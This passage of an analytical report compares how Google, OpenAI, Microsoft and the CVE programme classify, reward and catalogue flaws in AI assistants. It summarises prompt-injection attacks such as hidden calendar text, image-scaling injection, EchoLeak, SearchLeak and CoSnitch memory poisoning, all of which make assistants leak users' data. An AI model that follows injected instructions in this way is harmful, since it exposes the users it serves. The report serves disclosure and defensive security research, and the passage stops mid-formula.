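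That theft depended on the default configuration of Zapier, a service that links applications, which the researchers had connected to Gemini. That configuration approves every action without asking the user. Trail of Bits lists the work as a disclosure to Google and Genspark but mentions no reward. The only account of Google's response is a thin, automated summary for investors from AllMind AI. It reports that Google did not consider the problem a vulnerability in the default configuration because a user had to switch off a safeguard. If this is right, the researchers were referring to Zapier's default and Google to its own. A user who follows Zapier's instructions may never realise that a safeguard was available.

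| Report | What the victim does | What the attacker gains | Google's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FireTail | Asks Gemini about a meeting | The victim believes false details | No action |
| Tenable | Visits a website, later uses Gemini and clicks a link | Saved personal information and location | Abuse risk, reward within six days, model withdrawn |
| Trail of Bits | Gives Gemini an image while actions are pre-approved | Calendar data | Reportedly not a flaw in the default configuration |

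Google paid Tenable, whose attack sent private data out of the victim's account. FireTail's attack did not do this. Trail of Bits' attack did, but only with a permission that Google could attribute to somebody else's configuration. Neither deception nor concealment explains the different outcomes. Tenable's victim had to click a link that Gemini offered under false pretences, which is social engineering by any ordinary definition, and all three victims saw nothing wrong.

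Three reports are too few to prove a rule, and different analysts may have judged differently, but researchers can still take a practical hint from the pattern. Markopoulos could already make Gemini present a link of his choosing. If he had also made Gemini add some of the recipient's calendar data to that link, his report would have closely resembled Tenable's.

Trail of Bits recommends defending against image-scaling attacks by limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least by showing users the image that the model will receive. It considers the strongest defence to be requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

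### What Google's AI programme pays for

Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program on 6 October 2025 in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. The new programme took over AI reports from the abuse programme and put security and abuse awards in one table. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, a report belongs in the new programme if interaction with a language model or other generative system is integral to the problem.

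Awards depend on the product's tier. Google's flagship tier includes Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications, such as Gmail, Drive and Calendar. The standard tier includes AI Studio and Jules. The amounts below come from SecurityWeek, Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* and the news aggregator Particle News.

| Type of attack | Highest base award |
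|---|---|
| Changing a victim's account or data | $20,000 in flagship products, $15,000 in standard ones |
| Sending out sensitive data | $15,000 in flagship and standard products, $10,000 in others |
| Enabling phishing, or persistently manipulating what a victim's assistant works from | $5,000 |

Bonuses for quality and novelty can raise the top award to $30,000. For data theft, the gap between awards for AI flaws and conventional ones is smaller than it first looks. Google's older general rules list, as an example, a $13,337 award for a conventional flaw that leaks a user's saved address, the same harm as in the parcel bug. The $50,000 or more they list for SQL injection on Google's own main services assumes unrestricted access to a database.

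Google's managers admitted at the launch that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear", TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports, and the programme's treatment of prompt injection is still confusing. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine both report that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. Yet heise online lists prompt injections among the qualifying bugs if they are invisible to the victim and change the state of the victim's account. Google probably excludes injections that only change what the model writes and accepts those that have a further effect.

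Under the condition about invisibility, concealment counts in the researcher's favour only when the account changes as well. Google had used the same condition in its abuse rules, which also accepted injections into tools whose response is "used to make decisions that directly affect victim users". Markopoulos could have argued that deciding whether to attend a meeting, or whose invitation to trust, was such a decision. That argument is probably weaker now, because SecurityWeek's list of qualifying attacks under the new programme contains no equivalent.

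Google has explained its exclusion of jailbreaks more fully than most vendors. Its abuse team gives three reasons in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*: jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, it is hard to decide when two count as the same, which matters for paying the first reporter, and a model may have infinitely many. These are good reasons not to pay per jailbreak, but none applies to tag characters in a stranger's invitation, which affect the recipient's session, are easy to recognise as duplicates and have an exact fix.

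According to the same post, Google received more than 140 reports about generative AI in the first year. Google often struggled to reproduce the problems they described, but about one in six reports led a product team to make a change, which was similar to the rate across its reward programmes.

Google directs excluded content reports to each product's feedback function. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that it records the model version and the user's context, which engineers need to diagnose the behaviour. This is a sensible way to capture details that Longpre and colleagues found missing from most reporting forms. Google also planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks and other excluded flaws, which would fund the work without setting a price for each finding.

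### Legal terms and closed accounts

Google's published rules offer researchers less legal reassurance than GitHub's. The older general and abuse rules contain no promise to refrain from legal action and no waiver of Google's terms of service. Both require that testing "must not violate any law", which gives little guidance to a researcher whose test is legal only if Google authorised it. The general rules imply authorisation, since they warn that Google cannot authorise tests of systems that belong to its partners or cloud customers, but an explicit statement would give researchers more legal certainty.

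Researchers may target only their own accounts. They should create a separate one for testing, since Google does not guarantee that it will restore an account it disables because of the testing. A person who tested hidden text in invitations from their everyday Google account could lose their email and photographs.

Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. Google has confirmed that security researchers can rely on this exception when they report vulnerabilities through the feedback buttons, though it encourages them to send a detailed report through its bug-hunting site first. The exception applies only to Google's own usage policy and is not a promise of legal protection.

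Google is more permissive about publication. To be paid, researchers must give it reasonable notice and time to fix the flaw, but Google describes its approach as "we buy bugs, not silence" and often comments on researchers' drafts. Researchers whom Google has turned down, as it did FireTail, have no reward to lose by publishing.

### The four test reports under Google's rules

These results assume that the researcher tests Gemini with Gmail or Calendar, which are both flagship products.

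| Report | Google's likely classification | Likely reward |
|---|---|---|
| Self-only | Content issue, for the feedback function | None |
| Misleading-answer | Social engineering, as with FireTail | None |
| Data-theft | Sensitive data exfiltration | Up to $15,000 before bonuses |
| Banned-content | Jailbreak, for the feedback function | None, unless the researcher has a grant |

The misleading-answer result is more reliable than the equivalent guesses for Anthropic and Microsoft because it has a close precedent. Her best chance of changing it is to qualify for the category covering persistent manipulation of a victim's assistant. An invitation that misled Gemini about one meeting would hardly count, but one that planted a lasting false memory might, and could earn her up to $5,000.

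SecurityWeek describes qualifying data theft as a leak that happens without the user's approval, and Google's older rules reduce awards for attacks that need significant action by the victim. A researcher demonstrating data theft should therefore test with Google's default settings and show that the victim did nothing but ask an ordinary question.

### Automatic publication of the largest awards

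Google's *Expanding Transparency* sets out when the company will automatically publish vulnerability reports from its main programme, the Google & Alphabet VRP. A report qualifies if the researcher submits it on or after 1 December 2026 and earns at least $10,000 for it. Before publishing, Google will wait at least 30 days after the fix and at least seven days after it issues the reward and notifies the researcher. Researchers can propose edits and remain anonymous. The first reports should appear in early 2027.

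Google wants researchers and their AI agents to learn from successful reports. It receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long, because AI agents now help find flaws and write them up. Its Chrome programme already publishes all its security reports after a delay.

The announcement does not mention the AI programme, so it is unclear whether Gemini reports will appear. If they do, the $10,000 threshold will exclude many of them. Reports of phishing enablement or manipulated context would never qualify, because their awards are capped at $5,000 and stay below the threshold even with the largest bonus. Tenable's report might not have qualified either. It doesn't disclose the award amount, but under the abuse scale of the time, only a report that Google rated high for both impact and probability could have reached $10,000.

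Google also exempts reports from special events and grants that may involve unreleased products. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* records more than $400,000 in rewards from one invitation-only AI event in Tokyo in April 2025. Kotsovinos and Flynn put all of Google's AI rewards up to that October at just over $430,000. The two figures may not count exactly the same things, but most of the money apparently went to the kind of event that the exemption could cover.

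Refused reports earn no reward, so they will stay unseen unless the finder publishes them. The public knows Google's view of hidden calendar text only because FireTail published its report. A researcher who finds the same behaviour next year could search Google's archive, see nothing about it, and spend a week preparing a report that Google has already decided to reject. Duplicate reports, one of the problems Google describes, waste its time too.

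Refused reports can reasonably be kept private, because many are worthless and some describe weaknesses that still work, which could help attackers. But that risk is hard to reconcile with Google's reply to Markopoulos, because if a fix would make nobody safer, secrecy should not either. Google would not have to publish whole reports. Its general rules already list conventional issues that it usually declines, such as forged email senders and misleading redirects, and give a sentence or two of reasons for each. With a similar entry for hidden text, researchers would know what to expect and could dispute the reasoning.

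## OpenAI: separate bounties for security and for safety

OpenAI has two public bounties. It opened the first in April 2023 for security flaws, with rewards from $200 to $20,000, and excluded nearly everything a model might write. It opened the second in March 2026 to pay for some of the flaws that the first excluded, if they are reproducible and OpenAI can fix them. OpenAI also pays for one kind of jailbreak through a private programme, whose members sign a non-disclosure agreement.

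### The 2023 exclusion

Under the original rules, which TechTarget quoted at the time, "issues related to the content of model prompts and responses" were out of scope unless they also had a "directly verifiable security impact" on a service in the programme. OpenAI reasoned that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. It asked people to describe these issues on a feedback form instead, so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

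The exclusion was still in the rules in November 2025, below a warning in capital letters not to skim over it. By then the rules gave examples of what was out of scope, including jailbreaks and getting the model to pretend to reveal secrets or pretend to be a computer. Running Python in ChatGPT's sandbox, an isolated environment for code, was also out of scope because it is a product feature. Anyone who claimed to have escaped the sandbox had to include the output of a system command, and OpenAI showed what that output looks like from inside the sandbox. Presumably its analysts had seen many reports from people who thought they had broken into a server when the model was only simulating one.

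OpenAI's reasoning holds for jailbreaks, which nobody can fix one at a time, but not for tag characters. These are also "content of model prompts", yet OpenAI began removing them after Rehberger and others drew attention to them. The 2023 rule sorted reports by where the flaw appeared, even though its rationale depended on whether OpenAI could fix the flaw.

### What the safety bounty accepts

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Bug Bounty for issues that pose real risks of abuse even if they are not security vulnerabilities. The security bounty had by then rewarded 409 flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The new programme has three main categories:

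- **Agents.** An attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent, so that it does something harmful or leaks the victim's sensitive information. This category also covers an OpenAI agent that performs forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, and other potentially harmful actions if the harm is plausible and material.
- **Proprietary information.** A model's output reveals confidential information related to its reasoning, or a flaw exposes other company secrets.
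- **Account and platform integrity.** Someone evades a ban, gets past controls on automated use or manipulates the signals that make an account look trustworthy.

Only the agent category mainly concerns harm to users. The other two largely protect OpenAI, though users benefit indirectly when spammers can't evade bans.

OpenAI treats the theft of a user's mailbox through a hijacked agent as a safety issue. Under its announcement, flaws that let users exceed their authorised permissions go to the security bounty, but a hijacked agent uses permissions that the victim did give it, so no permission check fails. This is another case of the confused deputy. The distinction is technically sound, but it makes no difference to the victim, and Microsoft rates the same theft as a critical vulnerability if the victim doesn't have to click anything.

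ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program* reports that a qualifying issue must also have clear recommended steps or mitigations, because OpenAI "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". For flaws outside the listed categories, OpenAI decides case by case and looks for a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". OpenAI now applies its 2023 reasoning to each report instead of using it to exclude them all, which is an improvement.

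This is still a stricter demand than the parcel researcher faced, since she only had to show the bug and estimate its impact. An outsider cannot see how OpenAI builds its agents, and if David C of the NCSC is right, nobody can offer a complete fix for prompt injection. But an outsider can propose a limit on what the agent may do. For example, OpenAI could make the agent ask before it sends an email, or stop it from opening web addresses that contain the user's data. An engineer can make and test each of these changes separately.

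Jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI gives the examples of a model that uses rude language or returns information anyone could find with a search engine. Its wording is less clear about harder cases. OpenAI excludes all jailbreaks in one sentence, but in another it excludes policy bypasses "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", which suggests that a bypass with such an impact might qualify.

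### The 50% rule

OpenAI requires that an attack in which a third party's text hijacks an agent be reproducible at least 50% of the time. This is clearer than Microsoft's rule, which requires a reproducible flaw but gives no rate. However, OpenAI does not specify in its announcement how many attempts a researcher should make, which can affect whether an attack meets the threshold.

Suppose she sends her data-theft email ten times to her own test account, and the agent leaks data six times. The observed rate is 60%, but the true rate, which she would see over many thousands of attempts, could be well above or below that. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate a plausible range. For an observed rate p in n attempts, its two ends are

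(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.6 and n = 10, the centre is about 57% and the margin about 26 percentage points on either side.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval | Evidence that the true rate is at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 57% to 100% | Good |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% | Weak |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% | Just short |
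| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% | Good |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% | Just enough |

A few runs can be enough to show that a very reliable attack meets the rule, but an attack that works slightly more than half the time needs about a hundred.

OpenAI's analysts have the same difficulty when they check her work. If they also make ten attempts, an attack with a true success rate of 60% will succeed fewer than five times in about 17% of checks, and they may wrongly reject it. An attack with a true success rate of 40% will succeed at least five times in about 37% of checks.

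She can also overestimate an attack by picking the best of many wordings. If she tries 20 wordings ten times each, and each attempt has a 30% chance of working, there is a 62% chance that at least one wording will succeed six or more times. She should choose a wording first, then test it on fresh runs and report all the fresh results, including failures. She should also start a new conversation for each attempt and finish before OpenAI updates the model, since the calculation assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success.

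A conventional bug seldom faces a test like this. The parcel company's bug works every time. Some bugs are intermittent, such as race conditions, which appear only when two operations overlap at the wrong moment, but an engineer can usually confirm that they exist by finding the mistake in the code. Nobody can point to a faulty line in a language model, so the success rate is much of the evidence of a flaw.

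#### For and against the threshold

The best practical argument for the rule is the time triage takes. In the first days of the 2023 bounty, Bugcrowd, which hosts it, showed that about 75% of submissions got a decision within three hours, according to SC Media. If an agent takes three minutes over each attempt, a hundred attempts take five hours. Weak reports can overwhelm a programme. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that the open-source project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of unreliable submissions, some of them AI-generated.

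A high success rate also makes a repair easier to check. If an attack worked 60% of the time and then fails ten times in a row, the repair almost certainly had an effect, because without it ten straight failures would happen only about 0.01% of the time. If the attack worked only 5% of the time, ten straight failures would happen about 60% of the time without any repair. Engineers would need 59 straight failures to bring that chance below 5%.

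The argument against the rule is that attackers can send more than one message. An email that hijacks an agent 10% of the time is far below the threshold, but if attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 20 has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. If they are not independent, perhaps because the same safeguard catches every copy, the attacker can write to more people, as spammers do. A 1% success rate across 1,000 similar recipients gives about ten victims.

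The threshold may also encourage researchers to make attacks more dangerous before they report them. Someone whose attack works 30% of the time has a reason to keep refining it instead of telling OpenAI. Microsoft's severity test creates the same incentive.

The rule seems reasonable for deciding which reports get quick attention, but it is a poor measure of risk. OpenAI could keep 50% as the default and accept lower rates when an attacker can retry easily and without the victim noticing. It would then need to ask for the number of attempts as well as the percentage, which it should do anyway.

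### Routing and rewards

OpenAI's security and safety teams both triage reports, and they may move a report from one bounty to the other "depending on scope and ownership". A researcher who picks the wrong bounty should therefore lose little time, whereas Tenable and Rehberger had trouble finding the right channel at GitHub and Amazon.

Since November 2026, however, she could also lose a lot of money. OpenAI had raised its top security reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) describes a further increase for security flaws. Researchers can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses for critical flaws in ChatGPT, Codex and the API, and can still earn $100,000 for exceptional ones.

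Bonuses can raise OpenAI's largest reward from $100,000 to $171,925, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*. OpenAI multiplies the reward by 1.30 if the flaw is in a recently launched feature and by 1.15 if the report is high quality. The total implies another multiplier of 1.15 for the most loyal researchers. The same multipliers raise the $30,000 critical award to $51,577, the figure Clubic reports for a one-click takeover of a ChatGPT account, which would previously have earned $6,500.

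The safety bounty pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, and Help Net Security reports no increase for it. That maximum was slightly more than the old reward for the account takeover but is a small fraction of the new reward. DIGIT found that average rewards were much lower than the maximums, at $500 for the first two safety rewards and about $591 for security rewards over three months. Two payments are too few to compare the programmes, but the figures suggest that most researchers in either one earn hundreds of dollars.

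A hijacked agent that leaks the contents of an account does much the same damage as some account takeovers, so the reward can depend on which programme OpenAI assigns the report to. In its security bounty rules, OpenAI promises a detailed explanation when it downgrades a report. It should do the same when it moves a report to the lower-paying bounty.

Routing also works only within OpenAI. If Microsoft refers a report to OpenAI because the flaw is in the model, the researcher may not be paid by either company, since OpenAI's safety bounty covers only flaws in its own active products.

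### The private biology bounty

OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks, but only from researchers it has selected. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeated a fixed set of biological and chemical safety questions. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned a later edition into a permanent private programme for biology and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement if accepted. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the agreement for the spring edition covered all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

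The case for secrecy is stronger here than for almost any other input-handling flaw. A working universal jailbreak could help someone do serious harm, and it might also work on other companies' models, which OpenAI cannot repair. Publishing it after OpenAI's fix could still expose those models. Selecting participants also gives OpenAI a better idea of who is asking its models about dangerous biology, and why.

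But the agreement covers much more than the dangerous part. Participants must keep all findings and communications secret, so they presumably cannot reveal whether anyone won, how long OpenAI took to respond, or whether they thought the response was adequate. The published terms also mention no exception for warning another model maker. Anthropic, by contrast, promises in its bounty rules never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies. Keeping a jailbreak from the public is sensible, but if it also works on other companies' models, not telling those companies leaves their models exposed.

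The agreement may also leave an academic who joins the biology bounty with nothing to publish, and OpenAI offers $50,000 only to those who succeed. For ordinary flaws, by contrast, OpenAI offers to credit the reporter by name in any advisory it publishes.

OpenAI could publish the number of participants, the number of successful jailbreaks and the time to a fix without publishing any prompts. These figures would help outsiders judge its safeguards and would be of little use to an attacker. OpenAI has published something similar in an account of its work with American and British government institutes, which gave examples of improvements that followed joint testing of its biological safeguards. A company will choose flattering examples, so publishing the same set of statistics for every edition would be more informative.

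### Whether OpenAI protects excluded research

Microsoft's Copilot rules leave it unclear whether a researcher may test for flaws that the bounty excludes. In its security rules of November 2025, OpenAI explicitly promised safe harbour for "model issues research conducted in accordance with this policy", immediately after the list of excluded model issues. A researcher who followed the rules when testing a jailbreak was therefore protected but could expect no payment.

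The policy also gave her some protection from OpenAI's other terms, because it authorised compliant testing and took precedence over any inconsistent agreement. This is less explicit than GitHub's waiver of its site terms, but it should have a similar effect if, for example, the terms of service forbid getting around a safeguard. Neither provision guarantees that OpenAI will leave a tester's account open. That matters most for the safety bounty's category on evading bans, since a researcher may need a banned account to test it.

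SecurityWeek reports that the safety bounty follows the same rules as the security bounty, with some additions, so the safe harbour probably extends to it. Someone who plans to test jailbreaks should still check that the promise about model issues remains in the current rules, because OpenAI made it before the safety bounty existed. OpenAI's general disclosure page makes no legal promise of its own and refers researchers to the bounty for the rules.

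The protection has several conditions. Researchers may use only their own accounts, including the account that plays the victim. If they come across someone else's data, they must stop, report it at once and delete their copies. OpenAI also requires tests of the Model Context Protocol to comply with the terms of any third party involved. If a test passes through someone else's email service, that service's terms may well be stricter than OpenAI's.

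The most demanding condition is that researchers must keep the details of a vulnerability confidential until OpenAI authorises their release. OpenAI "aims" to do this within 90 days but does not commit to that deadline. If it has not replied by day 91, a researcher who publishes anyway has still broken the policy and may have lost her safe harbour. CERT/CC's 45-day policy does not depend on the vendor's permission in this way.

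It is also unclear whether researchers must keep excluded findings confidential. OpenAI's rule covers "vulnerability details", and OpenAI does not class an ordinary jailbreak as a vulnerability. But the safe harbour for model research requires compliance with the whole policy, so a cautious researcher would ask before publishing. OpenAI could easily settle this by letting people publish anything it has declined to treat as a flaw.

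### The four test reports in both programmes

These results combine the security rules of November 2025 with the safety bounty of March 2026.

| Report | Security bounty | Safety bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Self-only | Excluded as prompt and response content | Probably excluded, because no agent does anything harmful |
| Misleading-answer | Excluded as prompt and response content | Case by case, if the false answer could cause material harm |
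| Data-theft | Possible under the exception for security impact | Accepted if it works at least half the time, for up to $7,500 |
| Banned-content | Excluded | Excluded |

The self-only, misleading-answer and data-theft reports all use hidden text, and OpenAI already removes tag characters, so the researcher would need another encoding. Zero-width text might not be reliable enough. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, GPT-5.2 followed zero-width instructions often only when it had a code tool and decoding hints in the system prompt, so an email alone could easily miss the 50% threshold.

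She might do better to write the data-theft instruction in ordinary letters, because OpenAI requires the text to hijack the agent reliably but does not require it to be hidden from the victim. Google does count invisibility in a report's favour when the attack also changes the victim's account.

Hidden characters could help the misleading-answer report, however, because OpenAI would have a specific, discrete fix, which is to delete a known set of characters. Showing material harm is harder. A wrong meeting time would probably not be enough, but the same trick could make an assistant misread the bank details on an invoice, and the victim might then pay the attacker.

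The banned-content report belongs on OpenAI's feedback form, unless it concerns biology and OpenAI has accepted the researcher into the private programme. OpenAI doesn't pay for reports made on the form, although in a few cases it may reward academic research on model safety submitted as a paper.

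## CVE identifiers and reports that concern many models at once

Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each judge hidden text by their own rules, so a business that uses products from all four cannot look the flaw up under a common name. For conventional software, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme provides such names. Its rules also apply to language models, but vendors have mostly applied them to defects in the software around a model. A weakness that several companies' models share has no obvious place in the CVE catalogue.

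### Who assigns the numbers

MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the catalogue, lets other organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), assign identifiers. Many are vendors that number the flaws in their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit security policy.

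The vendor usually decides first whether a flaw gets a CVE identifier. Anthropic gained this right for its own software and services on 28 July 2026, when it became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), according to Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*. If a flaw is already public and the vendor refuses to assign an identifier or doesn't respond for 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether the vulnerability exists. If the flaw is still secret and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, the researcher has to open a formal dispute. A researcher who keeps a flaw secret to protect the vendor's customers is therefore in a weaker position than one who publishes it.

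The August rules help researchers in another way. A CNA must now let people request a CVE identifier without accepting terms that restrict the steps needed to assign and publish it, or it loses its right to decide first whether to assign one. A vendor could no longer keep that right if it accepted requests only through a bounty that imposes open-ended secrecy.

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may not refuse to assign a CVE identifier solely because the flaw is in an AI system or a cloud service. It should assign one whether or not a fix exists, so the lack of a known cure for prompt injection is no reason to refuse. If a CNA still cannot decide after a reasonable effort, it should assign an identifier.

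The CVE Program is stricter about filters. Getting past an inherently imperfect detector should not count as a vulnerability unless the detector is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. This probably rules out most jailbreaks, including the banned-content test report. But a filter for tag characters can be exact, so one that misses some of the 128 code points has a specific flaw.

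The data-theft report passes the test easily. The misleading-answer report is more likely to pass here than under Microsoft's severity table, because a false answer arguably harms the integrity of what the recipient reads. But CNAs should reject behaviour that has no security impact, so the result may depend on whether the vendor has an implicit policy that strangers cannot rewrite what an assistant tells its user. The same argument could apply to the self-only report if a stranger had planted the text.

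### Applications or models

The programme has struggled to give more specific guidance on AI. Its AI working group dates from August 2024, according to *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran. The group surveyed its members on which AI cases deserved an identifier, and in January 2025 the CVE Program (2025) recorded "surprisingly mixed results". That October, the CVE Board (2025) discussed the group's draft playbook for companies that release AI products. The group had found that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. The 2026 rules mention AI only as an example of a technology whose involvement does not by itself determine whether a flaw gets an identifier.

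NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for the same division. For example, if someone copies a model by querying it repeatedly, NVIDIA blames the application or service for allowing unlimited queries or returning too much detail, since the model was working normally.

This reasoning applies well to theft from a mailbox, which Microsoft can guard against by limiting what Copilot may do, but less well to tag characters, because the model maker can filter them for every application at once.

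A researcher could also appeal to the rule that CNAs should treat default settings as vulnerabilities if they cause surprising or poorly documented security behaviour. An API that passes on invisible text, which the model then obeys, seems to fit. The model maker could reply that the model learned to read tags and that this is not a setting, but that reply is weaker if the company could switch on a filter.

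### The weakness class for prompts

A CVE identifier names a particular flaw, and its record should cite the type of mistake involved, taken from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which MITRE also maintains. *CWE-1427* covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that the model fails to distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted it in June 2024, and MITRE added it to the list that November as a type of command injection.

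In one of MITRE's examples, a program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two numbered weaknesses. An attacker types a request for pirate verse after the second number, and the chatbot writes it. The programmer can stop this by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits. This fix works only because the program needs nothing except a number, so it would not work for an email assistant, which has to accept ordinary prose.

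In another example, the model is told to refuse requests for a secret in its system prompt, which supposedly reduces the risk significantly. That seems optimistic, given how often attackers find new wording. MITRE also suggests keeping the secret out of the prompt altogether, which is much better.

The class may not cover indirect prompt injection. MITRE says a different class might be needed for jailbreaks, or for prompts built from third-party sources that the product should not have trusted.

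GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in another vulnerability database, lists only 19 records that cite the class. This figure undercounts prompt injection because some cases are filed under other classes. For example, the catalogue files CVE-2026-26164, a Microsoft 365 Copilot leak described in VPN Central's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaws That Could Expose Sensitive Data*, under the general injection class CWE-74.

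### What Microsoft catalogued

Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to EchoLeak, an attack on Copilot. The attacker sent an email containing instructions that Copilot followed when the recipient later asked it a question. Copilot's answer included an image whose web address contained the recipient's data, and loading the image sent the data out without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft's description attributes the leak to "AI command injection", so the CVE record covers the model following the attacker's instructions. The attack also relied on gaps in how Copilot handled links and images, which engineers could repair with ordinary software fixes.

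SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) combined a link that put instructions into Copilot's prompt, a timing error in how the page displayed HTML, and a way around the page's security policy through Bing, according to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*. Only the link involved the model following instructions. According to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824*, Microsoft fixed the service in early June 2026, before the researchers published on 15 June, and customers had nothing to install.

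The CoSnitch vulnerability (CVE-2026-24301) involved an undocumented URL parameter in Copilot. According to Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)*, adding "autorun=1" to a link made Copilot run the attacker's prompt inside the victim's session. Sri Lanka CERT attributes the flaw to improper handling of URL parameters, an ordinary software defect.

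CoSnitch also had a hidden-text component, which United Nations University calls the most concerning part. A web page contained invisible instructions, and when the user asked Copilot to summarise the page, Copilot saved those instructions to its memory. The saved instructions survived password changes and could influence later answers. Microsoft titled the advisory "Information Disclosure Vulnerability", which describes the leak but not the lasting manipulation, so someone searching the catalogue for memory poisoning could easily miss it.

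Microsoft also assigned CVE-2026-24299 to reports from Rehberger about the business and consumer versions of Copilot. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* covers data theft through HTML previews, delayed use of tools, and instructions that persisted in memory. The CVE therefore appears to cover several techniques.

| Identifier | What the catalogue or advisory emphasises |
|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32711 (EchoLeak) | Command injection into Copilot that discloses information |
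| CVE-2026-24301 (CoSnitch) | Disclosure of information by Copilot |
| CVE-2024-3303 (GitLab) | Theft of a private issue's contents by prompt injection |
| CVE-2026-18733 (Amazon's Strands Agents Tools) | Prompt injection that bypasses a consent check before commands run |

In all four, the model's tendency to follow instructions matters because the product gave it access to something valuable, and none of them lists that tendency alone as a vulnerability.

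### Hidden text without an identifier

Amazon declined to issue a CVE identifier when it fixed a flaw involving hidden tags in its coding assistant in August 2025. Under the current rules, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) should publish a vulnerability and assign it an identifier if people outside the vendor need to act or assess their risk. Some customers may have needed to update the extension. The CVE programme lists no change to this rule in its recent revisions, so Amazon's decision is hard to justify. A year later, a CVE record was published for prompt injection in Strands, another Amazon tool, so such flaws can receive identifiers.

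FireTail's calendar report failed earlier in the process, because Google did not accept that it described a security bug. FireTail has published the details, so if it asked for a CVE number and Google refused, the question would go to a Root. The Root might well agree with Google, but FireTail would at least get a ruling under rules Google did not write.

Without an identifier, a customer's security software has nothing to match against its list of products, and researchers cannot easily tell whether they have found the same flaw. Zafran argues that the lack of common identifiers also means flaws take longer to fix after they are discovered. Reports without identifiers may get less attention too. In 2021, vendors paid more attention to Boucher's reports once the reports had CVE numbers.

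The lack of a CVE identifier matters less for a flaw in a hosted service, because customers usually cannot install a fix themselves. The CVE Board (2025) planned to propose a conference panel on "no-action CVEs", which cover flaws that require nothing of customers. These CVEs are still useful for investigations. A company that discovers leaked files in September may want to know whether its assistant had a flaw in June that could have exposed them, and it can learn this only from a dated public record.

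### Versions that change overnight

Customers can use conventional records to find out which versions are safe. The GitLab flaw affects, among others, versions from 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5, according to GCVE, so an administrator can check the installed version and decide whether to update. The vulnerable feature used a language model, but customers could install a repaired version of the software around the model.

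Copilot users have no equivalent version number. The CVE Program therefore accepts dates as well as versions, and it requires a special tag on records for products that exist only as hosted services. Dates work well when the vendor repairs a web page on a known day, but not when a company is testing two models at once or when the answer depends on the user's country and settings.

A date also implies that the flaw stays fixed, but a hosted model's behaviour can change without notice, as Claude Code's did. MITRE advises running each test several times and repeating the tests whenever a product gets a new model or updated weights. The catalogue could list the model, product, test dates and success rate for such tests, but a vendor would have to keep testing after the repair.

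### How a click changes the severity score

The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026) reports that Microsoft marked SearchLeak critical but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reported "10/10 critical". Microsoft's "critical" label comes from its own severity scale, while CVSS rates a flaw critical only if it scores 9.0 or higher.

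The gap between 6.5 and 7.5 probably comes from the click. In CVSS version 3.1, the score for a remote attack that needs no privileges and seriously harms confidentiality, but nothing else, is

6.42 × 0.56 + 8.22 × 0.85 × L × 0.85 × U

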